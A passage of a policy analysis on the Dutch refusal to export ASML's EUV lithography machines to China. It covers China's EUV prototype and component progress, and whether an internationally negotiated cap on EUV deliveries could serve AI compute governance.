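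The refusal will probably matter more in the next few years than it has so far. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 and the weakness of each chip to become a larger part of Huawei's problem. SMIC still has room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's "5 nm". But at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning, and each step would cost more than the last. TSMC, meanwhile, plans to be on "1.6 nm" by 2028.

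Huawei's alternative is to stack AI chips as it now stacks phone chips, but it does not plan to do so before 2030. Stacking lowers the yield because both dies have to work. If 70% of dies work, about half of all pairs do. For dies of 800 square millimetres, only about one pair in a hundred would work under Epoch AI's assumptions, before any losses in bonding. Huawei could test the dies first and bond only good ones, but it would still have to make about eight large dies for each one that works.

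## China's attempt to build its own EUV machine

Chinese chipmakers could give up much of their multi-patterning if a Chinese company supplied EUV machines. A state programme is trying to build one, and its prototype reportedly produces EUV light. There are no reports that the prototype has made a working chip, and most outside forecasts put a factory-ready machine well after 2030.

### The Shenzhen prototype

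Most of what outsiders know comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. They said a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor. The engineers failed to make it as compact as ASML's machine, so they built it many times larger to get more power. It was generating EUV light but had not produced working chips. The two people did not say whether it had printed any patterns.

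Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier close to Xi Jinping, oversees the chip strategy that includes the project. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers. Some of the former ASML engineers on the team work under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts, while a camera above each desk films the work.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Neither date is for mass production. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for mass production, which would be far more ambitious.

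In *Innovation under Pressure*, a study of China's chip industry, Triolo (2026) thinks it highly likely that the team has produced some EUV light, but the industry observers he consulted had seen no independent proof. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats the Reuters story as news of a light source rather than a complete machine. The prototype is probably more than a light source but less than a complete machine, since one of the Reuters sources said a state institute in Changchun had fed the light into the machine's optics.

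Later reports add little. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, August 2026) still described a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

More optimistic accounts are less well supported. In 2025, All About Industries repeated a claim that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan and planned mass production for 2026. Yu's remarks suggest that this did not happen. Some of Triolo's contacts believe that SiCarrier, a toolmaker controlled by the Shenzhen government, received a prototype in early 2025 and has been building a production line around it. In that best case, which Triolo calls speculative, Huawei could make small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027.

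Chinese announcements about lithography warrant particular caution. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that local governments, universities and companies have reason to exaggerate because they compete for money and recognition from Beijing. This concern applies less to the Shenzhen prototype, because its builders tried to keep it secret.

### How far the parts have come

**Light source.** In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, showed an EUV light source that produces just over 15 watts and, by the company's own account, has 90% Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company expects to take another three to five years to commercialise it. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main difficulties.

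ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 had sources of about 2 watts, according to WikiChip, so 15 watts is respectable for a prototype. But ASML's researchers have since reached 1,000 watts, more than 60 times the prototype's power, according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026).

Other Chinese groups are trying different designs. A Shanghai team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, uses solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers in ASML's machines. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost that the team converted 3.42% of the laser energy into EUV light, more than half the share that commercial machines achieve. Another design uses an electrical discharge to make the plasma that emits the EUV light. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* compared that source to Western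 technology from 15 years earlier and put its power at a twentieth of current levels.

**Mirrors.** The Reuters sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings largely on the difficulty of getting optics as good as Zeiss's. An EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7¹⁰). If contamination lowered each mirror's reflectivity to 65%, less than half of that would remain. A weak source and poor mirrors therefore compound each other's effects.

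China's progress with DUV, the older generation of machines, suggests that optics are a serious obstacle. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML. Engineers can take DUV lenses from used machines, but these can't be used in EUV machines, which need mirrors.

**Wafer stage.** The stage moves the wafer under the light with nanometre accuracy. Triolo writes that the stage, wafer handling and vibration control are among the easier parts to adapt from DUV machines. The Chinese company Huazhuo Jingke reportedly supplies a stage with an accuracy of 1 to 2 nm for a Chinese DUV machine, though sources define that figure differently. An EUV stage also has to work in a vacuum.

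**Masks.** Chipmakers write the patterns on EUV masks with electron beams. The leading machines come from IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan, and Triolo found no Chinese supplier with a comparable machine proven in production. The city of Hangzhou has announced an electron beam machine that it says can write lines 8 nm wide. CSIS notes that such machines are suitable for making masks but doubts that this one will have much commercial success.

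**Photoresist.** There is little public evidence about Chinese EUV photoresist. The resist has to print fine, smooth lines without needing too much light, and improving one of these properties tends to worsen another. A chipmaker with a weak light source may choose a more sensitive resist, which needs fewer photons. But photons arrive at random, so the number hitting a spot typically varies by 10% when the average is 100, compared with 1% when it is 10,000. The more sensitive resist therefore produces more random defects, even in a machine that works perfectly.

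### ASML's timeline as a yardstick

The table applies ASML's historical pace to the Chinese prototype of early 2025 to give a rough idea of how long the remaining work could take.

| Stage | ASML | China at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2006 | 2025 |
| First full-field test chips | 2008 | 2027 |
| Pre-production machine | 2010 | 2029 |
| First machines for volume production | 2017 | 2036 |
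| High-volume production | 2019 | 2038 |

ASML's history suggests that working chips by 2028 or 2030 are quite plausible. ASML needed only two years to get from a prototype to test chips, but another eleven to reach high-volume production. If China met its 2028 target and then kept to ASML's pace, it would reach high-volume production in about 2039.

The starting point is uncertain. Hofman dates ASML's prototypes to 2006, when it shipped them to research centres in Belgium and New York, and says a small team began work on them in 2001. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, and using that date would move the last Chinese date to 2043. ASML's 2006 prototypes may also have been more complete than the Shenzhen prototype is now.

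There are good reasons to expect China to be faster. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works for SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works. China also has some of the people who made it work. Triolo adds that AI design tools could speed up the engineering. Chinese chipmakers might also accept a much worse EUV machine because they cannot buy a better one, whereas ASML had to persuade chipmakers who could instead use multi-patterning with the best DUV machines.

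On the other hand, ASML missed its own targets even with help from Zeiss, American laboratories and the world's leading chipmakers. Stoeldraijer (2009) presented ASML's plans for a machine that would process 125 wafers an hour in 2012 and another that would process 150 in 2013. High-volume production began six or seven years after those dates.

Current forecasts vary widely:

- The bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, and compares its present abilities with ASML's in about 2004, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).
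- Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within a decade.
- Kwon Seok-joon, a Korean professor, thinks a "Chinese ASML" could emerge within a decade, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026).
- Triolo considers limited use on pilot lines around 2030 possible, but the scenario that he thinks best fits Huawei's current plans has no production-ready EUV machine by then.

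Several of these forecasts rely on ASML's history, so they are not fully independent of one another. Volume production seems very unlikely before 2030 and plausible some time in the 2030s. Nobody outside the programme has enough information to be much more precise.

### From a prototype to a factory machine

A prototype only has to print a working chip once, while a factory machine has to do so thousands of times a day, for years, with each pattern aligned to the one below. Bits&Chips writes that after ASML shipped its first demonstration machines, chipmakers took about another decade to trust EUV enough to use it in production.

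Speed alone greatly affects how many EUV machines a chipmaker needs. If SMIC used EUV for five layers on each of 60,000 wafers a month, its estimated advanced capacity for 2026, it would need 300,000 exposures a month. Two of ASML's latest machines, at 220 wafers an hour each, could just manage that if they never stopped. ASML's demonstration machine of 2006 processed about five wafers an hour, so SMIC would need more than 80 of those.

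A Chinese machine could be useful without matching ASML's. An immersion DUV machine that needs four passes for a layer finishes about 69 wafers an hour. An EUV machine at that speed would also save many etching and deposition steps. SMIC would need about six of them for the same work. Even a slower machine might be worthwhile for making small numbers of military or AI chips, where cost matters less.

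Building machines in quantity is another problem. According to Reuters, China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026. TrendForce reports a plan to build about five that year and 20 in 2027, and James compares the five with ASML's 130. China's EUV production will probably start slowly too.

### Whether the refusal speeds up replacement

ASML argues, most recently against the MATCH Act, that restrictions make Chinese competitors develop faster. Triolo describes this happening with etching equipment. The American controls of October 2022 cut off the supply of American tools, so Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC got their own tools into the country's leading plants and improved them through use there. Triolo expects that by 2028 new Chinese plants will be able to operate with half of their tools made in China, which he says was inconceivable in 2022.

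Chinese commentators make a similar case. In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), the technology analyst Ma Jihua said that American restrictions had limited access to some advanced equipment but had not stopped Chinese companies from replacing it. Another commentator, Xiang Ligang, expected Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, but did not say whether he meant EUV.

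The main reply is that China wanted its own machines long before 2019. CSIS points out that the government already treated lithography as a strategic technology in its 2006 long-term science plan. China also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. Triolo rejects the idea that China has always pursued self-reliance aggressively in chips, but the two accounts are compatible. The government wanted Chinese tools, while the chipmakers preferred to buy the best ones available. SMIC, for example, ordered an EUV machine in 2018.

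The success of Naura and AMEC is weaker evidence about EUV than it first appears. They had etching tools to sell when American ones became unavailable, and they earned money and experience from the sales. China had no EUV machine to replace ASML's, so SMIC went back to multi-patterning. The refusal gave China a stronger motive to develop EUV, but it did not give a Chinese toolmaker any sales.

The timing also leaves it unclear whether the EUV refusal prompted China's project. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The Dutch licence lapsed that year, but the United States also blacklisted Huawei, which now coordinates the EUV project. Huawei would have had a strong reason to want Chinese chipmaking equipment even if SMIC had received its machine.

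Annual figures for spending and staff on Chinese EUV research, starting well before 2019, would be better evidence, but China does not publish them. A sharp rise after the licence lapsed and before the wider American controls would support ASML's argument, while a steady rise from 2006 would support the reply.

DUV machines could provide another test, because ASML can still sell dry ones freely but needs a licence for immersion models. If Chinese chipmakers replaced immersion machines much faster than dry ones of similar quality, that would suggest the controls were responsible. The evidence so far is ambiguous. Triolo reports that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE was supposed to finish an immersion machine in late 2022 but took about three years longer. The machine reached SMIC in 2025, after the Dutch had tightened their controls, but work on it had begun before they did. Chinese officials also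 reportedly press new plants to use at least 50% domestic tools, which affects uncontrolled equipment too.

The refusal has probably sped up Chinese EUV work somewhat, though the measures against Huawei and the controls of 2022 may have mattered more. That alone would not make the refusal a failure. If it brought volume production with Chinese machines forward from 2045 to 2038, for example, China would still have gone without EUV for almost two decades in which it could otherwise have used ASML's machines. The drawback would be that China had its own supplier seven years earlier than it would have without the refusal.

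### How long the refusal can last

The refusal works only while China has no other source of EUV machines. A Chinese chipmaker would not need a Dutch licence to buy a Chinese machine, and the Dutch government could not withhold parts or service for it. Any influence the government still had would depend on how much better ASML's machines were.

That influence would probably outlast the prototype's first chip and fade over several years. The early Chinese machines would be few and slow, and they would still need masks, photoresist and inspection equipment. Until Chinese suppliers could provide those, Japan would have more power than the Netherlands to limit Chinese production with EUV.

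## What the refusal shows about a negotiated cap on EUV deliveries

Like the refusal, a cap on EUV deliveries to all customers would depend on ASML staying the only seller. Researchers and campaigners have published detailed plans for limiting AI hardware by international agreement, but the numbers in those plans apply to chips and computing power, not lithography machines. The refusal is the closest real example of a limit on EUV machines.

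### What proposals for AI agreements ask of chipmakers

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six would track chip production and three would send inspectors into chip plants. Most of the people who wrote the proposals are researchers or campaigners rather than officials.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let chip production continue under monitoring. A technical body would track new AI chips from the plant to a declared data centre and halt production wherever it could not track them. An executive council, made up at first of only the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, while leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly.

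Under the draft, nobody could sell AI chipmaking equipment to another member state unless the council agreed unanimously, after weighing the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Sales to non-members would normally be refused. This rule could work as a cap without setting a number. The United States could keep blocking EUV machines for China, and China could block them for Intel, Samsung and, if Taiwan took part, TSMC. To avoid blocking all these deliveries, the two would probably have to negotiate how many machines each side could have. The Netherlands would have no vote unless the council admitted it, which the draft allows for states with particular leverage over AI.

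The draft restricts equipment for AI chips but lets members trade freely in equipment for other advanced chips. It leaves the definition of AI equipment to an annex, and that definition is difficult because an EUV machine can make both kinds of chip. If EUV machines counted as AI equipment, the council would also control the supply of machines for phone chips. Otherwise, a chipmaker could buy them for phone chips and later switch to making AI chips.

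*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to equipment. It proposes an international register of critical chipmaking equipment, with EUV machines in the top tier. Companies would have to declare their equipment and record every transfer, and inspectors would compare the records with what they found at suppliers and chip plants. Governments would also allocate production quotas for AI chips, much as OPEC does for oil. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography machines.

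Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore treat access to lithography as a way to enforce a limit on chips. They cite the Dutch and American restrictions on EUV sales to China as a precedent for enforcement. Their examples of quota holders are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not on the list, so the paper gives little idea of what would persuade China to take part.

Other proposals say less about equipment:

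- Barnett and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check that a plant makes no more than an agreed number of chips, or only authorised designs.
- In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes an agreement among the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip plants. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to non-members and could receive technical support.
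- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Some campaigners want the Netherlands to act without waiting for a treaty. In December 2025 about 25 people joined a protest in Amsterdam organised by PauseAI, which wants ASML to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence. In July 2026 Barten and Kritika Maheshwari argued in the newspaper *De Volkskrant* that ASML should sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) shared their concerns but replied that only international agreements could put meaningful limits on AI.

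Both campaigns would extend the refusal to buyers in allied countries, but neither limits the total number of machines sold, so ASML could sell just as many to the remaining buyers.

### ASML's order book

ASML booked 48 EUV machines in 2025, and customers now want far more than it can build. *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* (Niederste-Berg) reports that EUV capacity is sold out until 2028 and that new orders are possible only from 2029. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that some customers are already trying to secure machines for 2030.

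Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the planned expansion will not be enough to meet demand. Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML may raise its capacity in 2028 by more than the 30% it had planned. Demand had already begun to exceed deliveries in 2025. ASML (2025) reported third-quarter EUV orders of €3.6 billion, or about 15 machines at that year's average price, while it was delivering about 12 a quarter.

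ASML's capacity therefore limits deliveries now, and a cap above that capacity would change nothing. Negotiators would have to set a cap low enough to stop the expansion or reduce current deliveries. A reduction before 2029 would leave customers without machines they had already ordered. Waiting until 2029 would avoid this, but ASML would deliver more than 100 machines first.

ASML's full order book would help a cap in one respect, because ASML has no spare machines to sell. Chipmakers that saw the cap coming could not easily stock up before it took effect.

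### How many machines a cap would prevent

Suppose a cap had begun in mid-2026, when 314 EUV machines were in operation. The table shows how many would be running three years later if none retired. The first row assumes that ASML delivers 50 machines in the first year and then achieves both of its planned 30% increases.

| Deliveries | Delivered in three years | In operation in mid-2029 | Growth |
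|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in the first year, then 30% more each year | 200 | 514 | 64% |
| 50 a year | 150 | 464 | 48% |
| 25 a year | 75 | 389 | 24% |
| None | 0 | 314 | 0% |

Refusing to supply China does not change these totals as long as other buyers take the machines. If Chinese chipmakers could buy five of the 50 machines each year, China would have 15 of the 464 in mid-2029, and other countries would have 15 fewer. An extra buyer would raise the total only when ASML had spare capacity, as it may have had in 2023, when customers postponed purchases.

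Because so many EUV machines are already running, a cap that halved deliveries from 50 to 25 a year would leave only 16% fewer machines after three years, and 31% fewer after ten, than there would be without the cap.

Counting machines also leaves out improvements in speed. ASML's latest standard machine has 37% higher output than the previous model, so 25 of them do the work of 34 older ones. Upgrades could matter even more. If ASML could fit its new 1,000-watt light source to all 314 machines and each then made 50% more chips, the gain would equal 157 extra machines, or more than three years of deliveries at 50 a year. Older models may not be able to use the new light source, but a cap would still need a rule on upgrades like the Dutch one for DUV machines.

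A cap might take years to affect AI chips, because they appear to need only a small share of the EUV machines already in operation. Nvidia needs very roughly 18,000 to 33,000 wafers a month for its large dies. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and a machine processes 160 wafers an hour for 80% of the time, four to seven machines could do that work. The number of exposures and the running time are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out memory and other companies' AI chips. But even 50 machines would be less than a sixth of those in operation.

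Chipmakers under a cap could still make more AI chips by making fewer phone and computer chips, and they would want to if AI chips earned them more. Phone makers would probably feel the shortage first. Treaty drafters therefore have good reason to limit AI chips directly. A cap on machines would do more to slow the growth of chip production over a decade or longer.

### The refusal and a cap compared

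| | The refusal | A negotiated cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The Netherlands, under American pressure | Every state that the cap binds, including China |
| Who is limited | Buyers in China | All buyers, and ASML's total sales |
| Level | Zero for China, with no limit elsewhere | An agreed number, either per year or in operation |
| Legal basis | EU export control law, which a Dutch minister applies | A treaty, plus new laws to carry it out |
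| Who checks | ASML and the Dutch authorities | Inspectors whom all parties accept |
| Who pays | Mainly Chinese chipmakers | ASML, its suppliers, chipmakers and their customers |
| How long it lasts | Until a minister approves a sale | An agreed term, with rules for renewal and withdrawal |
| What happens on a breach | The Dutch authorities act against the exporter | States apply penalties that they agreed in advance |

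The export refusal and a negotiated cap involve the same machines and the same seller, and most deliveries under a cap would pass through the same licensing system. The two arrangements otherwise differ.

### Running a cap through Dutch export licences

ASML already needs a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. A cap could use that system as follows:

1. The parties agree how many machines ASML may deliver in a year.
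2. The Dutch government issues licences up to that number, each naming a buyer and a plant.
3. Customs officers count the machines as they leave the EU, and inspectors confirm that they arrive.
4. Licences for parts and software depend on each machine staying where the buyer said it would be.

The refusal is good evidence that the second step can work when the Dutch government wants it to. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) concludes that American and allied controls have "successfully denied" EUV machines to China. Dutch officials refused the exports through an ordinary licensing office, without a new treaty.

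Having one seller also makes a cap easier to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that export controls concentrate AI hardware in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to help verify it. A limit on ASML's deliveries could reduce the number of governments further, because not every buyer's government would have to sign.

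A single limit on the number of machines leaving ASML's factory would be especially useful in the case of Taiwan, where TSMC has its main plants. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most states do not recognise Taiwan's government. If a treaty gave each country its own quota, negotiators would have to decide whether TSMC's machines counted towards China's. With a single limit, they could leave that question aside, though they would still need a rule for sharing out the machines.

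The refusal is weaker evidence about whether deliveries under a cap could be counted, because a limit of zero is easy to check. Any EUV machine found in China would show that something had gone wrong. If the limit were 25 a year, a 26th machine at a TSMC plant would look like all the others, and inspectors would need a complete list of deliveries to spot it. ASML has such a list, but no outside body publicly audits it.

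Inspectors could check the list using a method from arms control. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray it. Inspectors at ASML's factory gates could count EUV machines in a similar way without relying on the company's records. They would also have to check many other systems. ASML sold 113 new lithography systems of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Radar Digital, or more than one a day. At 50 EUV machines a year, about one in nine systems would count towards the cap.

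Inspectors at the buyers' plants would have to do more than read serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers. A dummy EUV machine would cost more to build than a dummy server, but the case is still a good reason to check that each machine runs. Avellar and Grunewald add that methods developed to enforce export controls could later help governments monitor AI agreements.

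Retired machines would need checking too. The draft treaty counts broken and retired AI chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. The same rule for EUV machines would cover the 26 that ASML says have been retired, which are hard for outsiders to trace.

### The cost of a cap

A cap of 25 EUV machines a year would roughly halve ASML's deliveries, which now run at about 50. At the 2025 average price of €240 million, it would lose €6 billion a year, or about 18% of its 2025 revenue. A complete halt would cost it about 35%, not counting any lost service income.

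The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act, which JP Morgan expected to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, suggests that a negotiated cap would be hard for the Dutch to accept. The ministers object partly because another country would be deciding for them, which would not be true of a treaty they had negotiated. But the size of the loss also matters to them, and the EUV refusal does not show whether they would accept one this large.

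ASML could recover some of the lost revenue by charging more. It would have to double its price to make up for losing half its deliveries, which is probably more than customers would pay. But customers who are already trying to order machines for 2030 might accept a large increase. In that case, chipmakers and the people who buy their chips would bear much of the cost. Zeiss and Trumpf would get fewer orders, and would lose revenue unless they could raise their prices too.

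A cap might be better for TSMC, Samsung and Intel than it first appears, because they already own many EUV machines and a shortage would protect them from new competitors. A newcomer such as Terafab would struggle to get any machines. Governments could auction the right to buy a machine, which would give newcomers a chance and raise money to compensate ASML. Or they could reserve machines for existing customers, who would then have a reason to support the cap.

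### Why a cap would need new law

The aims of Dutch licensing policy give officials wide discretion over sales to Chinese buyers. Officials would find it much harder to argue that a 26th machine for Intel endangers Dutch security when the first 25 did not. A Dutch minister who refused the sale on those grounds would probably face a lawsuit from ASML and anger from the American government.

World trade rules are another obstacle because they generally forbid export quotas, with exceptions for security and some other purposes. The states that signed a cap could agree not to challenge it, but other members of the World Trade Organization could still bring a case.

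A cap enforced only through export licences would also not cover deliveries within the EU, so a chipmaker could avoid it by building its next plant in Germany or Ireland. EU law generally prevents the Netherlands from limiting sales to other member states, though it allows exceptions for public security. An EU regulation limiting ASML's total production would be a safer basis for the cap than a Dutch rule.

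ASML probably could not solve the problem by capping its own output. EU competition law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position by limiting production in ways that harm its customers. If ASML cut deliveries without a legal order, its customers could accuse it of trying to raise prices.

New laws of this kind are possible. The draft treaty cites the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States joined it and then changed its Clean Air Act to ban those chemicals. The EU has also limited production before, through national milk quotas from 1984 to 2015. But legislation takes time and needs votes, and the Dutch government has maintained the refusal without new legislation.

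### What China could be offered

If China agreed to a cap that gave it no EUV machines, it would be accepting its present disadvantage in writing. Weaker states have sometimes agreed to unequal limits when they received something in return. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the tonnage in large warships that the United States and Britain were each allowed. In exchange, those two countries agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But many in Japan came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

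**Deliveries within the cap.** If China received five of 25 machines a year, it would have 15 in mid-2029, less than 4% of the world total. Even that small share would matter, because the first few machines would be the most valuable to China. Just two of ASML's latest machines, running continuously, could let SMIC give up much of its most difficult multi-patterning.

The United States would therefore give up most of what the refusal achieves. It might ask for inspectors in the Chinese plants and a ban on making AI chips there. China could accept those conditions and still gain a great deal, because it could make its phone chips in those plants and use more of SMIC's older production lines for AI chips.

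A cap on EUV deliveries to other countries would slow China's rivals, and China would gain from that even if it received no machines. If the cap covered only ASML, China would not have to give up anything.

For the same reason, the United States would be unlikely to accept a cap on ASML alone. Chinese chipmakers make their advanced chips on immersion DUV machines, which the American Enterprise Institute calls a critical gap in the controls. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow by 78% between the end of 2025 and 2027. Under a cap of 25 EUV machines a year, the number outside China would grow by only 24% by mid-2029. American negotiators would probably insist that the agreement also limit immersion machines or the number of AI chips that China makes.

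They would also want the cap to cover EUV machines made in China. How much China would lose by agreeing depends on how long the cap lasts. China is unlikely to produce its own EUV machines in volume before 2030, so it would lose very little under a cap that ended then. Under a cap that lasted until 2040, it would have to limit deliveries of a machine it has spent years trying to build. China would therefore prefer a short agreement, and the United States a long one.

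Under a cap, China could receive ASML's full list of EUV machines and send its own inspectors to check it. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, is a precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their declared strategic weapons were.

Chipmakers would not like a list of machines by plant, because it would help a competitor estimate how many advanced chips TSMC or Samsung can make. The inspectors could limit the damage by publishing only totals, but China would then have to trust the inspectors. Data alone also seems a weak inducement, because it would help China check that others were keeping their promises but would not improve China's own position.

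**Relief from other controls.** The United States could relax its restrictions on AI chips or chipmaking equipment in return for China's agreement. Recent diplomacy gives mixed signs about whether it would. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up shared guardrails for advanced AI models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). They were still in dispute over chip exports. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, American chip controls began to shift after the visit, but Washington's messages had been inconsistent.

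*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to keep export controls out of their AI talks, and favours a modest exchange of technical practices over anything like an arms control deal. Leaving out export controls may well make the talks easier, since they are among the most disputed subjects between the two countries. But it would also exclude a cap on EUV machines and the concessions most likely to persuade China to accept one.

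The refusal may make American officials less interested in a deal. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and good security preserved its lead in AI. It would have more reason to negotiate once Chinese chipmakers began to catch up, but by then China might have its own EUV machines and less need for ASML's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns of a similar problem for controls on AI hardware in general, because these controls depend on chip production staying concentrated in a few companies.

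### If a state takes the machines and leaves

If China joined a cap, received 15 EUV machines and then withdrew, the machines would still be in its plants. Shared export controls do little against a country that has already bought what it needs as a member. The draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years.

The history of the NPT shows that the worry is reasonable. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state that leaves keeps what it has learned, even if the remaining members agree to punish it.

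The remaining members would have one advantage if China left, because EUV machines need constant maintenance. The Dutch government could immediately stop parts, software and service. Production would probably decline within a year or two, unless China had stockpiled parts or learned to make them. An AI chip, by contrast, can run for years without any help from Nvidia. For the first few years after a withdrawal, having sold China an EUV machine might therefore be safer than having sold it the chips that machine could make.

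The refusal doesn't show how well cutting off service would work, because ASML has never had an EUV machine in China to service. China would also keep what its engineers had learned from running EUV machines in production for several years, experience that the builders of the Shenzhen prototype lack. Negotiators could reduce the risk by limiting deliveries to one or two machines a year, so that China would always have further deliveries to lose by leaving the agreement. But this would make the offer less attractive.

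China would also have reasons to fear a withdrawal. If the United States left and the cap collapsed, American companies and their allies would still own more than 300 EUV machines, with ASML's engineers available to maintain them. China would have only the few it had received, and the Netherlands could refuse to service those.
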